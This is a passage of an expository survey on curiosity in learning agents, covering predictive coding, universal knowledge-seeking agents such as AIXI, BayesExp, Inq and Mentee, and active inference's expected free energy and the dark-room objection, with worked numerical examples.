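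The account makes sense of both strengths and difficulties in autism. Autistic people often do well at visual search and at learning exact associations, where details deserve a high weight. Van de Cruys and colleagues expect trouble when several cues compete and nobody says which one matters. They cite a 1997 study in which autistic children answered questions about filmed social scenes less well than other children, but only when the scenes contained several cues. In a 2009 comparison of tests of planning and self-control, the autistic and comparison groups differed on all the open-ended tasks but on none of the more constrained ones.

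However, these findings came before the theory, so they were not tests it could have failed. Van de Cruys and others later reported that autistic people have particular difficulty separating signal from noise across different tasks, including the perception of moving dots. This fits the theory but doesn't favor it over alternatives. The Transmitter's *The predictive coding theory of autism, explained* describes two possibilities, that the brain forms inaccurate predictions or that sensory input overrides accurate ones. In 2026, Tan, Zhang and Xing's *Prediction Processing Deficits in an Uncertain World* still called for systematic validation of three competing prediction-based theories.

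One reason progress has been slow may be that, in the Gaussian update, the weight on an error depends only on the ratio of the two precisions. A sensory precision of 4 with a prior precision of 1 gives a weight of 0.8, and so does a sensory precision of 1 with a prior precision of 0.25. Researchers who measure only how far people revise their estimates therefore cannot distinguish overly precise errors from overly weak expectations. The theory plausibly accounts for some findings but is not yet an established explanation of autism.

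### A missing variable looks like a bad sensor

Precision multiplies prediction errors that a model already computes, so it has no effect on a variable that the model lacks. It can weaken a signal as easily as strengthen it, so it may narrow what an agent takes in.

Precision weighting can make a missing variable harder to discover. Suppose glare from a lamp shifts a robot's camera readings by 2 cm, in one direction when the lamp is on and in the other when it is off, and the lamp is on half the time. The remaining noise has a variance of 0.25. A robot whose model includes the lamp can correct for the glare, give the camera its full precision of 4 and weight its errors at 0.8. A robot without a variable for the lamp sees errors with a variance of 4.25, so it estimates the camera's precision at about 0.24 and cuts the weight to 0.19.

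Given its model, the second robot is right to rely less on the camera's readings, because it has correctly estimated how badly it predicts them. But the errors it now discounts contain the evidence about the lamp. If it gave those errors more weight instead, its estimate of the mug's position would swing back and forth with the glare, and its model would still not include the lamp.

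## The most an ideal information-seeker can learn, 2011–2021

A robot without a variable for the lamp cannot learn about the lamp, whatever weight it gives to its errors. To study curiosity without this limit, theorists have imagined agents whose hypothesis class contains every world that a computer program could simulate. Ray Solomonoff showed in 1964 how such an agent could learn. It treats every program as a hypothesis, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. No computer can do this exactly, but theorists can use the idea to study how much an agent could learn if neither its hypotheses nor its computing power limited it.

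Marcus Hutter built on Solomonoff's method to define AIXI, an agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all these worlds. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because a "teacher" has to supply its rewards. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has no teacher, and its only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible.

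Such an agent's model can't gain structure, because it contains every computable structure from the start. The agent can only shift probability between worlds. But it can still improve its coverage and extend its reach, and the theory is mostly about how much it will do so.

### Seeking entropy or information

Orseau's original agent seeks entropy, so it prefers plans whose outcomes it finds hard to predict. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced entropy with information gain. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define both agents for a finite lifetime. If $h$ is the history so far, $\theta$ the unknown world and $o$ everything the agent will observe in the rest of its lifetime, the two agents choose plans that maximise

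$$V_{\text{entropy}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(o \mid h)\right] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{information}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid h, \theta)}{p(o \mid h)}\right]$$

The first is expected surprisal and the second is expected information gain, so they differ by the aleatoric entropy. That term is zero in a world without randomness, so the two agents rank all plans alike there.

In a world with randomness, an entropy-seeking agent has the noisy-TV problem. An entropy-seeking household robot would roll a fair die forever and never open the garage to check the light, because each roll has $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits of entropy and the light has only 1 bit. An information-seeking robot would open the garage and check the light.

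Leike and Hutter found that entropy can mislead an agent even when nothing it sees is random. Some of Solomonoff's programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than one. In their example, one action reveals which of two worlds the agent is in but has a 90% chance of ending either world. Another action reveals nothing and has a 50% chance of ending it. The informative action scores lower (0.432) than the useless one (0.5). Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one changes the scores to 1 and 0.

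Orseau and colleagues proved that their information-seeking agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which an ordinary Bayesian agent may not learn. With Solomonoff's weights, any Bayesian agent eventually predicts the results of the actions it takes, but if it never opens the fridge, it may stay wrong forever about what is inside.

### A fixed supply of information

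However well it explores, an information-seeker can expect only a limited total. Let $h_t$ be the history after $t$ steps. On average, the information gained at each step equals the fall in the agent's uncertainty about $\theta$. When the falls are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel, as they did for the robot rewarded for learning progress:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\,I(o_t;\theta \mid h_{t-1})\,\right] = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\left[\,H(\theta \mid h_T)\,\right] \le H(\theta)$$

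This is the chain rule for information. $H(\theta)$ is the entropy of the prior (the agent's starting beliefs), and the remaining uncertainty cannot fall below zero. The result holds however the agent chooses its actions, as long as it uses only its history and perhaps some random numbers of its own.

This is why the robot's coin of unknown bias could yield no more than 1 bit. If the robot tosses it forever, the expected gains add up to exactly 1 bit. A world of $n$ independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, can yield $n$ bits. If the robot ignores any step worth less than 0.01 bits, it can expect at most 100 worthwhile steps for every bit of uncertainty in its prior.

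The limit applies to the average across runs, so a single run can exceed it. A head followed by a tail counts as a gain of 0.6 bits, even though the two tosses cancel out. If the next two tosses also cancel out, the total gain is 1.2 bits, but the robot still has no idea which coin it holds. About one run in ten begins with two such pairs.

The average is also over the agent's own beliefs about which world it is in. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses an argument that also covers the true world. If the agent gave the true world a prior probability $w$, the total information it can expect to gain there is at most $H(\theta)/w$. This bound can be very large if the true world seemed unlikely at first, but it is finite whenever the entropy is.

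### When the supply is infinite

The entropy is finite only if the prior favours simple worlds steeply enough. Leike and Hutter give a world $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. This prior has infinite entropy, even counting only the worlds that display some number $n$ for ever. A program can specify $n$ in about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, so each such world contributes at least about $1/(n \log_2 n)$ to the entropy, and these contributions sum to infinity.

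Leike and Hutter's agents still have finite scores because their lifetimes are finite. A robot that can receive only two different observations gains at most 1 bit per step. But as its lifetime is extended further, the prior does not limit the total number of bits it can gain.

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues instead used the weight $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, with $\varepsilon > 0$, because this makes the entropy finite, "which facilitates analysis". The extra factor $2^{-\varepsilon K}$ shrinks faster than $K$ grows, so the sum converges. The entropy grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. So whether even an ideal agent's curiosity must run out depends on its designers' choice of weight, and no obvious fact about the world would settle which choice is right.

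A finite supply of information may also be too large for an agent to exhaust. If a robot learned one yes-or-no fact per second, it would need nearly 32,000 years to exhaust a prior with $10^{12}$ bits of entropy. Over a normal working life, the speed at which an agent can collect information would then limit its learning much more than the entropy would.

The derivation does not cover a true world to which the agent gave no probability. The robot that believed all coins were fair, for example, had a prior entropy of zero. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states the usual assumption that the data come from a source in a known, countable class. Even the class of all computable worlds can leave out the true one. An exact Bayesian agent with that class is not itself computable, so a house containing two such agents is outside the class of either. Leike constructs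 a larger class that solves this particular problem.

If a model could gain hypotheses, the amount of information available to learn could also grow, by at most 1 bit for each new independent yes-or-no variable. The chain rule does not explain where such variables would come from, so the limit does not settle what happens when agents add structure to their own models.

### Exploration that fades

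A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI may stop exploring long before it has learned all it can. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second either never pays, which has a prior probability of one half, or pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent discounts rewards by a further tenth for each step of delay. At the start, it expects 0.5 from always taking the first action and 0.5875 from trying the second once, so exploring is worthwhile. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is now worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up and will never find out if the second action starts to pay at step 1,000.

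Researchers have looked for agents that avoid such mistakes in every computable world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a way of acting is its expected future reward, discounted and rescaled to the same range. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, the difference between its value and the best possible value goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the difference, averaged over time, goes to zero.

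BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore, achieves the weak version by switching between two modes. Leike and Hutter describe the rule as follows:

1. Calculate the most information the agent could expect to gain in the next $L_t$ steps.
2. If that exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, explore for $L_t$ steps as the 2013 knowledge-seeking agent would.
3. Otherwise, take one step towards the highest expected reward.

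The threshold falls towards zero over time, and $L_t$ is long enough to cover nearly all the future rewards the agent cares about. If the prior has finite entropy, the limit on total expected gain explains why exploration becomes rare. Every burst before step $t$ had an expected gain of more than $\varepsilon_t$, so the expected number of bursts is at most $H(\theta)/\varepsilon_t$. With 1,000 bits of prior entropy, a threshold of 0.1 bits and bursts of 50 steps, the expected number of exploration steps is at most 500,000, which is 5% of the first ten million. BayesExp's designer has to lower the threshold slowly enough that this percentage goes to zero.

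Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the agent that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, and it achieves the strong version. It plans "expeditions" of every length $m$, each designed to gain as much information as possible in $m$ steps. If $V$ is the expected gain from an expedition and $\eta$ a constant, Inq takes the expedition's next step with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta V\right\}$$

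Otherwise, it seeks reward. It decides afresh at each step whether to continue an expedition, so long expeditions are rare, but they are always possible while there is something to gain. The guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time.

Cohen and colleagues compared an approximate version of Inq with BayesExp and with Thompson sampling, which picks a possible world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that world were real. The agents had to find a single source of reward in a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, all three did about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp beat Thompson sampling, which acted at random whenever the reward in the world it had picked was too far away for its six-step planning. These are small tests of a very general theory, but they fit the expectation that information gain leads an agent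 to explore the edge of what it has seen.

As Inq learns, its probability of exploring goes to zero, but it can still explore infinitely often on a finite amount of information if its explorations become rarer and yield less. Suppose the expected gain from a one-step expedition at step $t$ is $1/t$ bits and $\eta$ is 1. Inq then explores with a probability of about $1/t$, so the expected number of explorations is about 14 in the first million steps and about 21 in the first billion, and it grows without limit. The expected gain at each step is only $1/t^2$ bits, because Inq gains $1/t$ bits with probability $1/t$. Those gains add up to less than 1.65 bits over all time.

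### Every event happens or becomes impossible

Endless exploration is dangerous in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can reach any state from any other. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption and proved that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or "incapacitated".

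They need one assumption about the true world, which they call No Heaven. It rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1, which would mean nearly perfect rewards forever. The agent may still receive a perfect reward from time to time.

The first half of the proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the robot can press a red button on any day, but presses it nine times and then never again. Now imagine a second world, identical to the real one except that the tenth press brings perfect rewards for ever. If a program can simulate the real world, another can simulate this one. The robot's experience fits both worlds equally well, so it would act the same way in both. In the second world, it could get a value of 1 on any day by pressing the button once more, but it never would. Since its actual value stays below 1 by some margin, it would not be asymptotically optimal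 there, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of presses, so the robot must press the button infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this result to every computable sequence of actions, begun from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

The second half is about chance. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would bring the event about with at least some probability $p$. Because the agent keeps trying that plan, the probability that the event hasn't happened after $N$ separate tries is at most $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 0.01, this bound is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. So every event either happens or the opportunities to bring it about end. Almost the same result holds for weakly optimal agents, except that the opportunities need only stop occurring regularly.

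When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself, noting that psychiatric hospitals treat even a pen as a means of self-harm. This interpretation is plausible for most physical robots, but the theorem does not distinguish a robot locked in a cupboard from one whose surroundings have become permanently safe.

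Of the results here, this theorem comes closest to guaranteeing that an agent's reach keeps widening. The robot will eventually open the garage, climb to the attic and do anything else that remains possible, including the fatal actions. But the theorem gives no time limit, and the wait may be longer than any real machine's lifetime.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. AIXI gives it up when it decides that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question. In an online discussion titled *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter argued that people don't search for piles of cash left at random on the pavement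 because they have abstract knowledge of how their goals can and cannot come about. An agent with such knowledge could dismiss the world in which the tenth press leads to heaven and would no longer need to do well there, but it would do badly if that world turned out to be real.

### The cellar stairs

Orseau and colleagues proved in 2013 that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This is probably because the agent seeks information gain. Once trapped, it would have nothing more to learn and would lose the chance to learn elsewhere.

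How much protection this gives depends on what is left to learn. Suppose the robot has 20 bits to collect around the house. It thinks the cellar stairs are equally likely to be harmless or to wreck it, and that there is nothing else to learn in the cellar. If it tries the stairs first, it gains 1 bit by finding out which is true and has an even chance of collecting the other 20, so it expects 11 bits. If it explores the house first and then tries the stairs, it expects 21. The robot therefore stays out of the cellar until it has explored the house, then tries the stairs because they are the only thing left to learn about. A pure information-seeker would avoid a trap it was certain of, but it would eventually test one it only suspected.

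An agent that looks only a few steps ahead won't even postpone the test. Suppose the robot is at the top of the stairs and each step around the house yields half a bit of information. An agent planning a one-step expedition would then choose the stairs, because it doesn't count the information it would lose afterwards. With $\eta$ set to 1, as in the 2019 experiments, Inq would go down with a probability of at least one half at the first step. Inq plans its expeditions on the same principle as the 2013 agent, but its short expeditions don't look far enough ahead to give it the same protection.

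### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Mentee, an agent Cohen and colleagues propose in the 2020 paper, never explores by itself. At each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets a mentor choose. The mentor may be a person or another program, and need not be especially good at the task. The more Mentee expects watching the mentor to teach it about the world or about how the mentor acts, the more likely it is to defer.

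Mentee has two guarantees, both with probability 1. First, its probability of deferring goes to zero, because its prior has finite entropy and the mentor can therefore teach it only so much. Second, in the long run its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position:

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty}\left(V^{\text{Mentee}}_t - V^{\text{mentor}}_t\right) \ge 0$$

The proof assumes that the classes Mentee considers include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, and that Mentee doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Mentee could trivially match the mentor by always deferring, but that would take up the mentor's time forever and leave Mentee no chance of doing better.

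Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, sources of reward and traps. A source gave 1 point with probability 0.75 on each visit, while a trap took away 30 points at every step from then on. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Each cell had four possible contents, so the layout holds at most 200 bits, which it reaches if all four are equally likely. Mentee's hypotheses also included $15^{100}$ possible mentors, one for every way of assigning a set of permitted moves to each cell, which adds about 391 bits.

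Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It also outperformed its mentor, deferring to it on only about 7% of steps. The comparison with the other agents isn't quite equal, since only Mentee had help from a mentor that knew where the traps were. But the results show that an agent can use a safe but aimless mentor to learn enough to outperform it.

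Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Mentee may still destroy itself while seeking reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to parents, who let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck until the child can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. Mentee also explores only where the mentor goes. If the mentor never opens the garage, Mentee may still go in because it expects a reward there, but not merely to find out what is inside.

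## Expected free energy and the dark-room objection, 2012–2025

Knowledge-seeking agents look for observations that will change their beliefs. Active inference seems to start from the opposite aim, because it holds that living things keep their surprisal low. A creature with that aim would apparently do best to find a dark, silent room and stay there, because everything in it would be easy to predict. Yet animals explore and play, and most people would soon find such a room unbearable. The answers to this objection show whether curiosity follows from the theory or has to be added to it.

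### What the creature expects

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprisal depends on a creature's model as well as its sensations. Sensations in a dark room hardly vary, so their entropy $H(s)$ is low. But the theory concerns average surprisal under the creature's model $m$, or $H(s \mid m)$, and this can be high. Suppose a mouse's model gives a 1% chance of being in darkness in any given hour. Each dark hour then has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. The surprisal is only about 0.01 bits for a cave animal whose model puts the chance at 99%, and Friston points out that animals adapted to caves exist.

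Thornton, the information theorist, objects that the theory fits whatever an animal does if its model may contain any expectation, and predicts that animals will seek out dark rooms if the model may contain none. Friston accepts that the theory is tautological and compares it to natural selection, where the animals that exist are the ones fit to exist. Clark, the philosopher, finds the account a little too accommodating because it leaves open how much of the human mind it explains.

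A further difficulty arises if the mouse can learn. After a week in the dark, an ordinary Bayesian model would come to expect darkness, and the surprisal would disappear. The mouse would leave the room only if its expectation of light persisted despite the evidence, which would make that expectation more like a goal than a forecast.

An agent can also leave a dark room without exploring. A mouse that expects its familiar, well-lit cage could return there and never look at anything new. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues therefore treat the search for new states as a separate question in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013). *The Problems with Prediction* also separates the complaint about avoiding stimulation from the complaint that the theory cannot explain play and exploration. It adds that repairing the theory with evolved expectations invites the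 charge that the theory is trivial.

### Dancing, drinking and the Homeostatic Room

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection. They argue that hunger does not answer it, because someone lying in the dark can predict quite accurately that they will get hungrier and then die. They are also unsatisfied with the answer that people predict they won't linger in dark rooms, since one could equally say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still. They compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that such explanations are either false or so flexible that they explain nothing.

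They also ask why a prediction should lead to action at all. A thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can remove the error by drinking or by giving up the prediction. If the prediction cannot be revised, it is hard to see how anyone could fast or refuse water they know to be unsafe.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that organisms make optimistic predictions, for example that their glucose levels will stay adequate even during a famine. The precision of a prediction helps determine whether the organism acts to fulfil it or revises it. On this account, a hunger striker's social expectations temporarily have higher precision than their bodily ones. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, answer instead that leaving the dark room increases prediction error now, but what the agent learns outside reduces it later, so an agent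 that minimises error over the long term has to be curious. They concede that this may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail.

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room and call it the "Homeostatic Room". It meets every bodily expectation, but they doubt that anyone would stay. One could extend the optimistic predictions to seeing friends and going on hikes, but that would bring desires back into the theory under another name. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem, because the theory seems to imply that people should make them come true, yet someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to keep an eye on them. Seth and colleagues also do not specify whether the "long term" is a day, a lifetime or the history of a species.

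Colin Klein, a philosopher whose earlier work Sun and Firestone draw on, also criticises the optimism reply. He argues that fitting the behaviour is not enough, because a theory of motivation should describe how brains produce it with limited space, speed and energy. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends the wider theory but points out that an agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about sitting in the dark. The argument has not moved far since 2012. When the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the dark-room objection in a book, a review titled *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* again answered that surprise is always relative to a model.

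Sun and Firestone are right that these expectations function as desires. This does not necessarily refute the theory, since a theory can express goals as probabilities, but it means that low surprisal alone does not determine where an agent will go. The long-term answer is more promising as an account of curiosity, and it has a definite formula.

### From free energy to expected free energy

Variational free energy concerns observations the agent has already made. Let $o$ be an observation, $s$ the hidden state of the world that produced it, $p$ the agent's model and $q(s)$ its current belief about the state. Then

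$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\left[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\right] = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\right]$$

The first term on the right is surprisal, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The second term, which is never negative, is the divergence of the agent's belief from the exact Bayesian posterior. Free energy is therefore never less than surprisal, and the agent can reduce free energy by improving its belief.

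A plan needs a different score, because its observations have not happened yet. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, traces the usual one, expected free energy, to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues. For a plan $\pi$ it is

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\left[\ln q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde{p}(o,s)\right]$$

Here $q(s \mid \pi)$ is the agent's prediction of the state under the plan. The tilde marks a deliberately biased model, in which the observations the agent prefers are more probable. It is usual to write this model as $\tilde{p}(o)\,q(s \mid o, \pi)$, that is, the preferences multiplied by what the agent would believe after each observation. Substituting this gives

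$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \tilde{p}(o)\right]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)\right]\right]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

The agent favours plans with a low $G$, and raising either value lowers $G$. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, use the same two names. Pragmatic value measures how well the expected observations match the agent's preferences, and epistemic value is expected information gain. Both are in nats, so a gain in one can offset an equal loss in the other. If the preferences make one observation twice as probable as another, its pragmatic value is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, higher.

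### A mouse in a T-maze

*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) shows how the two values interact in a simulated maze. A mouse starts at the centre and has two moves. The cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and a reliable cue in the lower arm indicates which. Once the mouse enters the left or right arm, it cannot leave. The correct arm yields cheese 98% of the time, and the calculations below assume that the other yields it 2% of the time.

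The mouse's first look at the cue reduces its uncertainty about where the cheese is from $\ln 2$ to zero, so it gives 0.69 nats of information. A second look would give none, because the cue would show the same thing. Entering an arm is also informative, but slightly less than the first look because of the 2% exceptions.

In the simulation, the mouse's preference is +6 nats for cheese and −6 for an empty arm, relative to the centre and the cue. The table compares this mouse with one that dislikes an empty arm no more than the centre.

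| Next move | Epistemic value | Pragmatic value, empty arm −6 | Pragmatic value, empty arm 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, first visit | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Either arm, without seeing the cue | 0.60 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Cue, second visit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indicated arm, after seeing the cue | 0 | 5.76 | 5.88 |

If an empty arm is as bad as cheese is good, the two preferences cancel at even odds. The mouse goes to the cue first, because the cue is 0.10 nats more informative than an arm, and then goes to the cheese. Multiplying both preferences by 100 would not change its first move, because they would still cancel. But if an empty arm is neutral, going straight to an arm scores 3.60 and the cue scores 0.69, so the mouse skips the cue. It would do the same with any preference for cheese above about 0.2 nats.

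The simulated mouse visited the cue first in all 50 trials. Sajid and colleagues also tested an agent that maximised only pragmatic value. It chose to visit the cue as often as it chose to wait at the centre.

### Where the cheese is and how the maze works

The mouse looked at the cue every time even though the cheese once stayed in the same arm for 20 trials in a row. Sajid and colleagues had removed its ability to learn from one trial to the next, so it began each trial at even odds. They distinguish uncertainty about the current state, such as where the cheese is today, from uncertainty about the model's parameters, such as how often it moves. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the total information splits into

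$$I(o;s,\theta \mid \pi) = \underbrace{I(o;s \mid \pi)}_{\text{about the state}} + \underbrace{I(o;\theta \mid s,\pi)}_{\text{about the parameters}}$$

Suppose the mouse can learn across trials but does not know whether to trust the cue, which is equally likely to be always right or completely random. For simplicity, suppose also that the correct arm always contains cheese and the other never does. Following the cue into an arm yields an expected 0.22 nats of information about the cue's reliability. As with the robot's coin, the expected total is limited, here to 0.69 nats.

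Information about the state has no such limit if someone keeps moving the cheese. A mouse that trusts the cue could gain 0.69 nats from it every day for the rest of its life, but it would only be learning where the cheese is that day, just as the household robot keeps relearning where its drifting mug is. Neither kind of information adds a variable to the model for the person who moves the cheese, unless the agent also considers changes to the model's structure, as some later versions do.

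### Does the theory derive curiosity?

Proponents often present epistemic value as an advantage over machine-learning systems, whose designers add a curiosity bonus by hand. Seth and colleagues, for example, write that epistemic value arises naturally from the mathematics. Seth's three co-authors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, had already questioned this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020).

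Millidge and colleagues started with variational free energy, kept all its terms and averaged over the observations a plan would bring. They call the result the free energy of the future:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\left[\ln q(s \mid o) - \ln \tilde{p}(o,s)\right]$$

This contains the agent's belief after the observation, $q(s \mid o)$, where expected free energy has its belief beforehand, $q(s \mid \pi)$. The average difference between the logarithms of the two is the expected information gain, so

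$$G(\pi) = \mathrm{FEF}(\pi) - I(o;s \mid \pi)$$

Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus an information term. Millidge and colleagues conclude that epistemic value is "present by construction". They also argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because variational free energy penalizes moving beliefs away from where they started.

Whether that penalty has any effect depends on how the preferences enter. If they enter as they did in the formula for $G$, and the agent's inference is exact, the penalty cancels and only pragmatic value remains. The cue then has no value in itself, rather than a negative one. Either way, minimising free energy in the future does not make the mouse curious. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, had already noted that such information terms can be interpreted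 as penalties for processing information as well as bonuses for exploring.

Millidge and colleagues propose replacing expected free energy with the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the future an agent predicts diverges from the future it wants. The new quantity has a clearer justification and contains the same epistemic value. However, it also rewards observations that remain unpredictable even when the agent knows their causes. They describe this as a further push to explore, but it brings back the noisy-TV problem, which expected free energy avoids.

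Supporters also derive expected free energy from the physics of self-organising systems. Wei notes that these derivations assume an agent's future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that it remains open whether real environments satisfy this. The claim that curiosity follows from first principles is therefore too strong for now, though the formula can still be used if it works.

In experiments with neural networks, the results depend heavily on the exact form of the term. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built a series of agents for dSprites, a simple task in which an agent moves a shape around an image. They tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of selecting actions, but only agents that maximised reward solved the task. One agent that minimised expected free energy apparently chose "down" repeatedly.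 It learned to predict the effect of "down" very well but gathered too little data about the other actions.

The epistemic term caused this behaviour. One network predicted the next state and another inferred it from the next image, and the term rewarded making their outputs as similar as possible. A measure of information gain should reward plans that make the outputs differ, because a large difference means that the agent has learned something from the image. This agent had in effect found a dark room, and "down" was also the least demanding action to repeat. The result does not count against the exact formula, and Wei cites other experiments in which epistemic value improved both exploration and performance. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right form of the term for deep networks remains unresolved.

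### Can a reward-seeker do without it?

An agent that cares only about reward may still seek information if it plans well. Suppose the mouse has ten moves instead of two, with a chance of a meal on every move it spends in an arm, and all other outcomes are neutral. If it goes straight to an arm, it can expect 5 meals. If it checks the cue first, it can expect 8.8 meals from its nine moves in the indicated arm. A planner that accounts for what it will have learned therefore visits the cue, gaining 3.8 expected meals. Wei calls this the Bayes-optimal policy and asks how close expected free energy comes to it.

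The standard version scores fixed sequences of actions, which Wei shows amounts to planning "open-loop", as if the agent could not use future observations to update its beliefs. On that assumption, visiting the cue and then the left arm yields 4.5 meals, half a meal fewer than going straight to the left arm. If a meal is worth 6 nats, the detour loses 3 nats of pragmatic value and gains only 0.10 nats of epistemic value. The mouse therefore skips the cue and gives up 3.8 meals on average.

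For Wei, epistemic value partly compensates for this defect in planning. The main theorem limits how far two open-loop planners can fall short of the Bayes-optimal policy, one with the information bonus and one without it:

$$\text{without bonus: } A + (C+1)\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon \qquad\quad \text{with bonus: } A + (C+1)\left[\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right]\varepsilon$$

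Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R$ the largest reward and $\varepsilon$ the average information gain under the optimal policy. $C$ caps how far the planners' behaviour can differ from that policy, and $A$ is the same for both. The bonus lowers the limit, but often only slightly. With $R = 6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor multiplying $(C+1)\varepsilon$ falls from 540 to 530.

The theorem compares worst-case limits, so it does not prove that the bonus helps in any particular maze. It also assumes the agents gain at least 2 nats at every step, a condition Wei chose partly for mathematical convenience. The cue in the T-maze provides only 0.69 nats. No agent could meet the condition indefinitely in a world with a finite number of unchanging facts.

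Friston and colleagues introduced a "sophisticated" version of expected free energy in 2021 that does plan with updated beliefs. It recognises the practical value of the cue, so the information bonus comes on top of a calculation that was already optimal. Wei warns that the bonus may now distract the agent from its task. How much depends on the strength of its preferences. If $\ln \tilde{p}(o)$ equals a reward multiplied by $\lambda$, plus a constant, the agent in effect maximises

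$$\text{expected reward} + \frac{1}{\lambda} \times \text{information gain}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the first look at the cue is worth 0.69 units of reward for its own sake, and with $\lambda = 10$ it is worth 0.07. As preferences become stronger, the sophisticated agent approaches the Bayes-optimal policy and looks only when the information is useful, whereas the standard agent approaches an open-loop reward-seeker, which may not look even when the information would be useful.

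### The cost of leaving the dark

We can use the same exchange rate to calculate when an agent will leave a dark room. Suppose a mouse in the dark can step into the light for one move, see the cue and return, but cannot reach the cheese. If it has no preference between dark and light, it will go, because the look is worth 0.69 nats. If its preferences make darkness twice as probable as light, stepping into the light carries a penalty of $\ln 2$, also 0.69 nats, and the mouse is indifferent. At nine to one, the penalty is 2.20 nats, so the mouse stays in the dark and doesn't learn where the cheese is.

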